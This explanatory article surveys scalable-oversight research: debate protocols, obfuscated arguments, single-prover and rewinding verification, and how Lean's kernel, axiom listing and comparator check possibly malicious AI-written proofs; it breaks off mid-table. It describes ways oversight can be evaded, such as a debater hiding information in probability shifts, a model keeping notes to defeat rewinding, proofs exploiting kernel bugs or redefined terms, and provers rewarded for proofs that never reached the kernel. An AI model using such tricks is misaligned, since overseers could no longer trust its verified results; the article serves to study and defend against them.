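*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using one strong model to help question another. The two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a judge, who may be a person, decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur can't find the best move but can count the score after two strong players have finished a game.

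In a debate about a proof, a prover defends it and a challenger attacks it. Suppose the proof goes from an assumption S to a conclusion C in 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps, each following from the one before. The judge can check any single step but cannot read them all.

1. The prover states what the argument has established by the halfway point. Call this statement M.
2. If the steps don't really lead from S to C, they fail to lead from S to M or from M to C. The challenger picks the half that it considers faulty.
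3. The prover states the midpoint of that half, the challenger picks again, and so on.
4. After 10 rounds, 1,024 steps remain in dispute. After 20 rounds only one remains, and the judge checks it.

If every step is valid, the challenger ends up attacking a valid step and loses. If the proof is flawed and the challenger always picks a faulty half, the prover ends up defending an invalid step and loses. Either way, the judge follows 20 choices and checks one step. In a real proof, a step may rely on results from hundreds of pages earlier, so each midpoint statement has to list everything that later steps still need, and that list can be long.

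Random spot checks do much worse. A single invalid step can make a proof fail, and if one of N steps is invalid, k checks find it with probability k/N. Twenty checks among 1,048,576 steps would find the error about once in 52,000 tries, and an even chance of finding it takes 524,288 checks. Random checking works better when errors are common. If 1 percent of steps were invalid, 300 checks would find at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

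Halving also works when nobody has written the steps out. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below one million, of which there are 78,498. Suppose a prover claims 78,499, and the challenger asks for separate counts of the lower and upper halves. The true counts are 41,538 and 36,960, but the prover's two counts have to add up to 78,499, so at least one of them is wrong. The challenger picks a half with a wrong count and asks the prover to split it again. After at most 20 rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number, such as 91, is prime, and the judge can check that 91 = 7 × 13.

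Irving and colleagues also imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The challenger must name the *first* flaw, so it can't move on to another objection whenever it loses one. The dispute might end with the inference that there is only one free functor, because the free functor is the left adjoint of the forgetful functor, there is only one forgetful functor, and a functor has only one left adjoint. Someone who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, which is reasonable, since people may easily miss a flaw in a sentence whose terms they don't understand.

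Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this holds. Whether it holds matters beyond mathematics, because *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) bases an argument for an AI system's safety on debate.

### How much work debate takes

In the 2018 theory, both debaters have unlimited computing power, but real models don't, so an honest one might lose because refuting a lie takes too long. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed doubly-efficient debate, which saves effort for both the honest debater and the people who judge. The honest side can win with little more work than the problem itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgments, however long the argument is.

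In return, the prover has to write out the entire argument in enough detail that a patient person could in principle check all of it. The method therefore saves people from reading a long proof, but it can't help with a result that has no argument a person could check.

The fixed number also depends on experts always giving the same answer to the same question. When they might disagree, the prover states how likely an expert is to accept each step, say 75 percent. If the challenger objects, the judge polls experts about that step. The number of judgments then grows with K², where K measures how strongly small changes in these probabilities can affect the final verdict. In a proof of T steps that all have to pass, K can be as large as T, and the method then saves nothing.

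Even with K = 1, the protocol as printed requires 192 × 150² × ln 100, or about 20 million, judgments of the disputed step. These constants are used to prove a theorem, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved this theorem in Lean, with slightly different constants.

A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), counts how much the judge has to read. It uses a method called cross-examination, in which the prover writes out every step and the challenger points to one that is wrong. Suppose a computation consists of 2²⁰ elementary operations, each with two input bits and one output bit. The challenger needs 20 bits to name an operation. The judge reads those 20 bits, plus the operation's two inputs and its output, for a total of 23 bits. Doubling the length of the computation adds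 only one bit to this total.

They also prove that this is close to the minimum, since the judge must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the question. But the result puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, so it leaves out the time a challenger needs to find the faulty operation. The number of bits read is also a poor measure of the work of judging a written proof, where a single step may take pages of context to understand. OSVerify, a practical method similar to cross-examination, has one model name an error and another test it.

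### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest prover can defeat the halving method with an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use prime numbers to illustrate obfuscation. If someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes, a standard test quickly shows that the product, x, isn't prime. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method finds them in a reasonable time.

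Now suppose a prover falsely claims that x is prime. It divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both models can determine that at least one range does, but neither can identify which. The challenger has to guess which range to dispute, and the prover divides that range into ten again. After about 600 rounds they reach a single number, which almost certainly doesn't divide x. The judge confirms this, and the prover wins the debate.

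A proof that spells out every step is much less exposed to this trick, because a challenger can check it line by line. The danger is in the steps a prover leaves out, such as the "standard arguments" that the First Proof referees complained about. If a challenger asks for details about one of these steps, the prover can reply with ten further claims that neither model can settle.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose solving this by changing the challenger's task. The challenger, now called the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and labels the estimate too high or too low, and it receives a larger reward the further off the estimate is.

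If one of ten claims is false and the estimator can't tell which, it can give each a 90 percent chance of being true. A prover that can't find the false claim either will usually pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. Dividing that claim in the same way reduces the error to 0.01. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw it can't locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find suitable probabilities without using much more computation than the prover, provided each round involves only a few claims.

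The new rules make an honest prover's task harder, because an estimator can cast a little doubt on every claim. If an argument has 100 steps and each independently has a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37 percent. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each claim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε.

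A conclusion reached by weighing evidence can be quite stable. Suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. Changing the conclusion requires overturning a quarter of the favorable studies, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

Proofs are as unstable as an argument can be. Suppose a proof needs all q of its steps, and one of them, chosen at random, is false. Each step is false with probability only 1/q, but the proof certainly fails, so ρ = q, the highest possible value. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of times the argument divides. For the million-step proof, halved 20 times, ρ is 2 and the guarantee is 1/2²¹, or about one two-millionth, while the final round alone can be worth up to 1. Such a small signal would be practically useless for training. An honest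 prover would have to find a more stable way to divide the proof, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

A false claim still loses on average even if the argument for it is unstable, so the protocol errs by rejecting valid proofs. For oversight, this is better than accepting false claims, but it would be a significant drawback for a developer who wants new theorems.

The theory has also needed correction. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

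### Doing without an honest opponent

Debate depends on an honest opponent. If both models miss or hide the same error, the judge never hears about it. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, July 2026) looks for protocols that work with a single untrusted prover.

In one protocol, the prover records every answer it claims the oracle would give, and commits to the record so that the answers can't be changed later. It then shows that these answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier asks the real oracle a random sample of the same questions and compares the answers.

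A sample can show that most of the recorded answers are right, but it can easily miss a few wrong ones. The method therefore works only for robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the answers change. If the result stays the same when any 10 percent of the answers change, one run of the protocol samples 20 answers and accepts a false result at most half the time. Further runs reduce that chance.

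A proof isn't robust, since one wrong answer about one step can change the verdict. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But with three experts per step, two wrong answers on the same step would still be enough to pass a flawed proof, even one with a million steps. They also cite a proof that no single-prover protocol can efficiently check every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on all the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all.

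In their other approach, the verifier asks the oracle only one question, but the oracle's answers must follow a fairly simple polynomial formula, and there is no reason to expect a mathematician's judgments to do so. In both approaches, the verifier also needs a short, exact description of the computation. For a proof, this could be based on "Ask an expert whether each step follows from the earlier ones", but nobody could write one for much of the other work that people want to oversee.

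In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) make the single-prover approach more efficient by using the overseer's control over the computer that runs the AI model. The overseer saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks a different question. The model doesn't remember the earlier question, so it can't adjust its new answer to fit the earlier one. The method fails if the model can keep notes somewhere the overseer doesn't reset.

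One experiment measured how much work the prover and verifier had to do on a simple task, in which a program classifies a handwritten digit from many partial views of the image and the majority vote decides. The largest version involved about 67 million answers from the program, of which the verifier needed 80. The verifier took 12% as long as computing the vote directly, while the prover took almost 60 times as long. The chance of accepting a false result was less than one in a trillion.

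This shows that the method runs and what resources it needs, but the task was very easy to oversee. Reversing the vote typically meant changing about 30 percent of the answers. Guan and colleagues point out that a verifier could have estimated the majority without any prover, from a similar number of randomly chosen answers. They also did not count the work of restoring the prover's state, although with a large AI model each restoration means copying a lot of data.

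### Human error and hidden aims

Much of this theory treats a human judgment as correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) allows for mistakes by the person doing the checking. In its protocol, a person questions a language model about a fixed claim, rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it after enough successful ones. The paper bounds the chance of ever accepting a false claim, whatever the model replies, if the task limits both how often each check passes a false claim and how often the person gets a check wrong.

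More checks make a false claim less likely to pass but also give a true claim more opportunities to fail. Suppose the model answers adequately 99 percent of the time and the person checks correctly 98 percent of the time. The guaranteed chance that a true claim passes 20 checks is then (0.99 × 0.98)²⁰, or about 55 percent.

The method works best when each check has a good chance of exposing an error anywhere in the work. For example, multiplying two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) takes a long time by hand, but a simple randomized test catches a wrong product at least half the time. Checking one random step of a long proof is much less likely to catch an error, because only one step may be wrong.

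In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a second language model took the person's place and questioned the first about hard science and general knowledge problems. The answers that the questioning model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others.

A debater can also pursue other aims without affecting the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) shows that a debater often has several acceptable ways to win, and can choose among them to convey information about something else. It doesn't show that lying beats honesty. In doubly-efficient debate, for example, the prover could shift each stated probability slightly in one direction. The shifts are too small to lose the debate, but the information they carry can add up over many rounds.

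Holland and colleagues suggest checking for small deviations that persist over several rounds, which reduces this freedom but gives the judge more work. The problem hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, but matters more if people also rely on the debate to form opinions about other questions.

Some overseers want to check a result without seeing the confidential data behind it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that this is impossible in general when the result depends on an oracle, even with debate. It becomes possible if the oracle digitally signs each answer.

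### Experiments on debate and critique

None of these theory papers tests its protocol on written mathematical proofs, and several report no experiments. Most evidence on whether debate helps real judges comes from other kinds of questions.

The 2018 proposal included a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was a program that was given only six pixels of each image, and it correctly identified 59.4 percent of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. Irving and colleagues then had two debaters take turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They counted an image as a success only if the honest debater won against all nine wrong digits, which happened for 88.9 percent of the images.

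The liar had to commit to a digit in advance. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest side won only 74.4 percent of the time. Similarly, a prover that has written out its whole proof cannot change its argument later.

Later experiments, including *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), used people or language models as judges. According to Zhang and colleagues, judges did better when two debaters argued for opposing answers than when they questioned one debater who defended the wrong answer half the time. With human participants, many mistakes in the single-debater setup occurred because the debater obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out.

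Zhang and colleagues also describe a less encouraging experiment from 2020, in which each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the rest. The participants flagged some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. This result is a concern for any protocol that ends with a person checking a single step.

Style can sway human judges even when an opponent can object. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had language models write 68 debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect.

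The tricks moved verdicts toward the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They were applied equally often to the true and the false accusation, so the gain came from rhetoric, regardless of which accusation was true. The study was too small to establish the effect of any single trick. Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the effect in ordinary debates may be smaller. Mathematics leaves less room for interpretation than a detective story, but a proof can also be long and full of jargon.

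To tell whether a judge rejects a solution for the right reason, researchers need to know where the solution goes wrong. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected solutions in fields such as medicine, mathematics and programming, along with experts' notes on the errors. They asked models from 2024 and 2025 to say whether each solution was correct and to identify any error. Another language model then compared the models' explanations with the experts' notes.

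The mathematics set contains 95 correct and 95 flawed solutions. The best model at telling them apart reached an F1 score of 0.872, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of correct solutions that the model accepts with the share of accepted solutions that are correct. The highest rate of identifying the actual error in flawed solutions was 87.4 percent. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o recognized flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at saying what was wrong with them.

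Notes like these can also help researchers explain why debates fail. If judges become less accurate on harder problems, they may be struggling to evaluate real flaws, or debaters may be persuading them with false objections. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the verdicts alone, but they can use the experts' notes to check whether the debaters pointed to real errors.

The hardest test in the collection used arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model explained the flaw in only 40.1 percent of cases. Human experts did so in 26.4 percent, which suggests that people often disagree about what the error is. Recchia and colleagues conclude that models find flaws more easily when the final answer is also wrong. That clue is missing when a flawed proof supports a true theorem.

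## How a proof assistant checks a formal proof

In most of the methods described so far, a person or a language model decides whether a step is valid. In a proof assistant such as Lean, an ordinary program checks each step against fixed rules, so persuasive writing can't affect the result. People still have to make sure that the program works correctly and that it checked the right theorem.

### From source text to acceptance

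Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof. It states that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true.

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line contains the statement. The letters p and q stand for any two propositions, ∧ means "and", and h names the assumption that p ∧ q holds. The conclusion, q ∧ p, comes after the last single colon. The word "by" introduces instructions for building the proof.

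Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 7 has the type "natural number", and a function that doubles numbers has the type "natural number → natural number". Lean treats a statement as a type too, and a proof of that statement is an expression, or term, of that type. To prove q ∧ p, the prover has to produce a term of type q ∧ p.

The three indented lines are tactics, which are commands that build the term piece by piece. The first splits the goal q ∧ p into two smaller goals, q and p. The second takes the right half of h, which is a proof of q, and the third takes the left half, which is a proof of p. Together they produce this term:

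```
And.intro h.right h.left
```

And.intro is a basic rule that combines a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of A ∧ B. Lean passes the finished term to its kernel, the small part of the software that checks proofs. The kernel works out the term's type:

1. By assumption, h has the type p ∧ q.
2. So h.right has the type q, and h.left has the type p.
3. And.intro, applied to a proof of q and a proof of p, gives a term of type q ∧ p.
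4. This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the prover had put the two halves in the opposite order, the term would have had the type p ∧ q. A human reader might accept that, since the two statements mean the same thing, but the kernel would reject the term.

Real proofs produce far larger terms, but the kernel still only computes the type of a term and compares it with the statement. Sometimes it has to calculate before it can compare two types. To accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, for instance, it works out that both sides are the same number.

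### Why the prover need not be trusted

The kernel's check doesn't depend on how the term was found. An AI system could have worked it out step by step or found it after a million failed guesses. Tactics can be long programs with mistakes in them, but if a faulty tactic builds a bad term, the kernel should reject the term. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), applies the same principle to the elaborator, the software that turns source text into terms, and calls it "untrusted by design".

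A proof assistant's kernel is suited to overseeing a stronger system because a correct kernel never accepts an invalid proof, however capable the prover is and however many attempts it makes. With a fallible judge, each further attempt is another chance for an invalid proof to be accepted. If the kernel has a bug, a capable prover with many attempts is more likely to trigger it, so it helps that the kernel is small enough for experts to inspect closely.

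People also don't have to read the intermediate results. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Justin Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare parts of Anthropic's formal proof with the papers it follows. Asher reports that some intermediate results covered only the special curves the argument needs, and others used different definitions from the papers. These differences would matter to someone who wanted to reuse the lemmas, but they don't weaken the proof of the final theorem, because the kernel checked that the lemmas, as written, are enough to prove it.

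A rejection is much less informative than an acceptance because it shows only that a particular term doesn't prove a particular statement. The theorem may still be true, and the written argument behind the term may still be sound.

### What a successful build does not rule out

A user checks a whole project by building it, which runs Lean on all its files. A build can succeed even if the main theorem has no complete proof.

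In Lean, the placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. *The Math Is Haunted*, overreacted's introduction to Lean for programmers, demonstrates it on the theorem 2 = 2. The goal disappears from the screen as soon as the user types `sorry`, and it would also disappear if the theorem were 2 = 3. Placeholders are useful for planning a long proof and filling it in later. Lean displays a warning where one occurs, but a theorem that relies on an unfinished lemma in another file can still look complete.

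A project can also add axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones:

- **propext**: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- **Quot.sound**: when a mathematician decides to treat certain related objects as the same, they really do become equal.
- **Classical.choice**: if a type has at least one member, a proof can pick one.

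Someone who adds a fourth axiom may be adding a contradiction, or the theorem they were supposed to prove. In proofs by native evaluation, a compiled program does a long calculation and the kernel accepts the result without checking it.

Building a Lean proof carries a risk because Lean is also a programming language and tactics are programs. Building somebody's proof runs their code, which could interfere with the check or damage the computer. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, put Anthropic's Fermat code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, before trying to compile it. He explains in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, that AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files.

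### Checking that nothing has gone wrong

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain accidental mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a precaution and doesn't mean that most AI systems cheat. The manual describes four levels of checking, each adding protection to the one before.

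| Check | What happens | Problems it can newly detect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary build | The kernel checks the theorem as Lean processes the file | Gaps in the theorem's own proof, accidental mistakes in tactics |
| Listing axioms | A command lists every axiom the theorem relies on, directly or through other results | Placeholders anywhere in the proof, added axioms |
| lean4checker | A separate program sends the stored proofs through the kernel again | Results that bypassed the kernel, some errors in the surrounding software |
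| comparator | A tool builds the proof in a sandbox, rechecks it and compares the theorem with the one set | Deliberate deception, errors that not all the checkers share |

In Lean, the command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists the axioms its proof depends on. For a complete proof in ordinary mathematics, the list contains at most the three standard axioms. An entry called `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is unfinished. Recent versions of Lean also list a separate axiom for each native calculation. This check is enough for most honest work, but malicious code could interfere with it because it runs in the same Lean session as the code being checked.

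If a proof might be malicious, The Lean Language Reference recommends always using comparator. The overseer writes the theorem in a trusted "challenge" file, with a placeholder for the proof, and the prover supplies a "solution" file. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, the overseer also specifies which axioms the solution may use. Comparator then does the following:

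1. It builds both files in a sandbox and exports the results in a fixed format.
2. It confirms that the solution has the same theorem as the challenge, and that every definition used in the statement is the same.
3. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
4. It sends the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the overseer wishes, through an independent checker as well.

Comparing definitions in step 2 matters because a proof can be logically valid and still mislead people. *Adversarial inputs*, a guide to Lean's checkers, warns that someone could redefine a basic notion deep in the code, where a referee won't look. Suppose a solution redefines "prime" so that every positive whole number is prime. It is then easy to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since the eighteenth century. The kernel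 would rightly accept that proof, but comparator would reject it because the solution's definition of "prime" differs from the one in the challenge.

Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization runs comparator on every submission. The organizers of PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, have used a similar tool called SafeVerify for some entries, according to the tool's own page on Reservoir.

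After comparator accepts a proof, the overseer still relies on Lean's logic being consistent, on the sandbox and comparator working properly, and on the checkers not all sharing an error. The challenge file must also state the intended theorem faithfully, which no proof checker can confirm.

### Errors in the kernel

The software that people must trust is called the trusted base. For Lean, it includes the kernel and the software needed to run it, such as the compiler. For years, researchers found very few errors in the trusted base that could let a false theorem through, but in 2026 AI systems became good at finding them.

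In July, a researcher published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, although it was invalid. Three days later, another researcher traced this to a bug in the kernel, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after he reported it. De Moura emphasizes that the bug was in the program, not in Lean's logic.

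An outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the invalid proof because of an unrelated mistake that had already been reported and fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same mistake as the official kernel because its developer had closely followed the official design. Two checkers therefore give much better protection if different people designed them separately and users keep both up to date.

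A researcher at OpenAI then helped Lean's developers use an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to search for more mistakes. They found several, each of which Nanoda would have caught, and fixed them all.

Some people worried that an AI agent given a hard theorem might look for a kernel error instead of a proof. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, has not yet seen an agent try this unless someone explicitly asked it to. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he describes the apparent examples as publicity stunts. His experience is reassuring because he works on these checkers, but it is not a systematic search. Training is a separate concern, because a prover can learn to use a loophole without looking for one.

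### Proving that a checker is sound

Lean's developers responded partly by adding more checkers. Since October, Lean has come with four kernels besides the official one, as de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). The command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox, and its `--paranoid` option runs all the kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection, contained 36 checkers by early December.

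More checkers make it less likely that all of them share an error. Breitner wanted a stronger guarantee, a mathematical proof that a checker never accepts a false theorem. He first had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, build a checker that justified each step in a simpler logic as it ran. It checked a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main library, but the extra justification made it too slow for practical use.

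Claude wrote the checker that succeeded, con-leche, in Lean and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. "Consistent" means that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model interprets each type as a set and each term as a member of the set for its type. Lean's type False, which stands for a contradiction, is interpreted as the empty set. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of False, because that proof would have to correspond to a member of the empty set.

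This guarantee matters for every theorem. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a checker that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept a proof of any statement.

The consistency proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no sufficiently strong consistent system can prove its own consistency. Most mathematicians are comfortable with this assumption. The proof is about con-leche's source code, so it can't rule out errors in the compiler that turns the code into a running program.

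The argument that con-leche is consistent is not circular, because the official kernel checked the proof. Con-leche's own acceptance of the proof would not be enough, since a broken checker might accept it too. An undiscovered error in the official kernel would undermine con-leche only if the consistency proof depended on that error, and people can test this by running the proof through other kernels. Once they have established that this one proof is valid, they can use con-leche to check any number of others. If a prover later exploits an error in the official kernel to get a false theorem past it, con-leche should still reject the theorem.

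The argument is weaker if the AI system that wrote the consistency proof might have used such an error deliberately. Nothing suggests that Claude did, but the possibility is a good reason to recheck the proof with kernels that Claude did not write.

To guard against compiler errors, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language. He then used the tool Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. The two programs depend on different compilers, which are unlikely to contain the same error, so de Moura suggests running both.

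The extra safety doesn't slow down checking. On all of Mathlib, con-leche executes 31 percent fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds on eight threads. For comparison, *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports that the lean4lean checker takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the official one. The lean4lean developers are still proving their checker correct, and de Moura expects the proof within a few months.

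### Formal checking as a training reward

Developers can also use a proof checker to train a prover. They give the prover a formal statement, run Lean on each attempted proof, and reward the attempts that Lean accepts. A correct proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so training can't favor proofs with gaps, as it could if a judge always missed a certain kind of gap.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof brought this method to wide attention in 2024, when it solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. To produce training material, a language model had translated a large collection of written problems into millions of formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. AlphaProof then trained on the proofs that Lean accepted. For the hardest contest problems, it also practiced on variations before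 solving the original.

Some of the automatic translations were wrong, but a prover can still learn from proving or disproving a mistranslated statement. A wrong translation does much more harm when someone wants to certify a specific theorem.

Later systems include Seed Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, and a series of provers from DeepSeek. In a May 2025 discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) argued that DeepSeek's researchers had relied too heavily on the part of Lean that users interact with. If that part drops a theorem, the kernel never receives it and so reports no errors. A training program that treats "no errors" as success would then reward a proof that doesn't exist. Rute recommended checking the axioms and comparing the theorems before and after the prover's work, and SafeVerify and comparator now do both.

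Another drawback of a formal reward is that a proof with one small gap scores no higher than nonsense. A prover that succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts therefore gets almost no guidance on how to improve. Developers can reduce this problem by splitting a theorem into lemmas, each with its own reward.

Feedback from Lean is also useful outside training. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes Claude writing formal proofs while it works on new results, apparently to test its ideas, much as it runs numerical simulations.

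### What a formal proof costs

Buzzard began working on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, with £1 million in funding over five years. He had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents formalized a complete proof in 11 days.

The first attempts went badly because the agents lost track of each other's work. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which, and they used the map to choose what to prove next. Before trying to prove a statement, they usually had other agents check that it was true as written, which caught several false statements early.

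According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the people involved occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents also built on earlier human work, including Mathlib and 106 files adapted from Buzzard's project and one other project. The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems and uses only the three standard axioms. Comparator confirmed that its final statement matches the one in Mathlib.

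The agents produced about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. Anthropic hasn't published the cost, and Buzzard wonders in Xena's *FLT* (2026) whether the company spent more than his £1 million. Individuals can afford smaller projects. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize, in three days, Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

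The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is about 13 million lines long, including some 2.5 million lines of automatically generated boilerplate. Ullrich (2026) found that it is split into 60,475 files, while Mathlib has 8,312. Most of the files are short, probably because Prove2Me gives each interesting theorem its own file and keeps statements separate from proofs.

Checking a proof this large requires a powerful computer. Buzzard's own computer soon ran out of memory, and he could compile the proof only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The build took nearly 20 times as long as Mathlib's, although the proof has only about five times as many lines. The code is public, so anyone with a similar machine can repeat the check. But an outside check is less independent when the company that produced the proof also supplies the computer.

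De Moura mentions an even larger project, a formal proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem of more than 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. He acknowledges that the current method of exporting a whole project and rechecking it with external kernels doesn't scale to this size. Even if checking time grew only in proportion to length, con-leche would take about 11 hours to check a billion lines at the speed it reached on Mathlib. Lean's developers are therefore working on more compact export files and on incremental checking, which would let external kernels recheck only what has changed.

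## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't compare that statement with what a mathematician had in mind. Formal verification therefore doesn't rule out errors of translation, as Klowden and Tao point out. Somebody has to judge whether the statement is faithful, meaning that it expresses what the mathematician meant. AI systems now write many formal statements through autoformalization, the machine translation of written mathematics into a formal language.

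### Fermat's Last Theorem with zeros

Fermat's Last Theorem becomes false if the natural numbers start at 0, and Buzzard shows on his blog Xena how easily this can happen in Lean. In slightly different notation, his example is this definition:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 2 < n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ℕ stands for the natural numbers, and the arrow means "implies". The statement is false, although the code looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, the two sides are equal. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes the statement.

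Lean compiles the false version without an error because the code only defines a statement and contains no proof. The mistake does little damage if the goal is to prove the statement, since the kernel will reject every attempt. It matters more if an AI system is also allowed to disprove the statement, because a one-line disproof would pass the check.

### Statements built on thousands of lines

Anyone who reads Lean can spot the zeros in Buzzard's example, because the definition uses only natural numbers, addition and powers. The Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, is much harder to state. Mathlib doesn't yet have some of the concepts the conjecture needs, such as the cycle class map. Xena reported in November 2026 that a formal statement proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures relied on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. A mistake in any definition the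 statement uses could change what the statement means, even if its last line looks correct.

*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection covering the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven prize problems, contained such a mistake. Its definition of the spaces in the Hodge conjecture imposed conditions that only a space with no complex points could meet, so the conjecture held trivially. Buzzard contributed a formal proof of this. A review in September 2026 also found that the code left the cycle class map unspecified, so anyone could set it to zero. Fixing only the first mistake would have made the formal statement false.

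The collection now marks its Hodge statement and its statement of the Yang–Mills problem from quantum physics as incomplete. A two-dimensional toy model could have satisfied the existence part of the Yang–Mills statement.

Axiom Math's finished proof of the classification of finite simple groups imposes the same burden. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The file with the formal statement imports over 250,000 lines of code, and about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

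He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definitions had left out a group, the statement would have been false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, because a longer list makes it easier to prove that every group is on it.

### Mistakes that make a theorem easier

The inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds for any two non-negative numbers a and b, illustrates which mistakes a prover will expose. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) uses it to explain how formal statements come to differ from their sources. The examples in the third and fifth rows of this table come from that paper.

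| Assumptions in the formal statement | What is wrong | Provable? |
|---|---|---|
| a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 | Nothing | Yes |
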